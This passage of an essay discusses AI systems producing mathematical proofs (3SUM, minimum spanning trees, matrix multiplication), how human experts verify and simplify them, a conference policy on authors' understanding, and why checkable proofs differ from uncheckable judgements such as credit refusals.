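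Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians intend, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof. Mathematicians can therefore be sure of a theorem even if nobody has followed its proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists such formally verified deduction among the scientific abilities in which AI systems already surpass people.

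In some cases, people have gone further than checking. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Standard methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, this saves only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, so the interesting question is why the improvement is possible.

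An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. Vassilevska Williams writes in a note on the paper that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. This is good evidence that they understood it, because it is hard to improve an argument without knowing which parts are essential. It is also better evidence than a clear summary, which someone can write without being able to use the ideas.

A similar case concerns minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as towns that need cables between them. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify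 and clarify the result.

OpenAI's models discovered a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, and outside researchers have likewise found their own proof of it, Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). So people can understand at least some of what the most capable machines produce. But these examples may be unusually favourable, because they involve leading experts and proofs that those experts managed to rework. They don't show how many of the hundreds of other manuscripts people will come to understand, or how long that will take.

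Mathematicians and computer scientists can no longer assume that researchers understand the papers they write. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), from a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now requires a video in which an author explains the work. This should expose some authors who understand very little, but a fluent speaker could repeat an explanation written by an AI system. Asking authors to adapt their proof to a slightly different problem would be a better test, though it would take much more of the reviewers' time.

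Understanding a proof perfectly reveals little about how the machine found it. When people simplify a proof, they may remove the few remaining traces of the machine's route to it. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A reader could master every successful proof and still not know why the model solved those problems and not the others, or which problem it would solve next.

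Mathematicians can often accept this, because a proof can be checked without knowing how it was found. Most of the judgements that people want machines to explain can't be checked that way. A lender, for example, has no equivalent of Lean to establish that an applicant should be refused credit. It can see within a couple of years whether someone it lends to repays, but it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Any evidence that the refusal was sound therefore has to come from studying how the machine makes its decisions.
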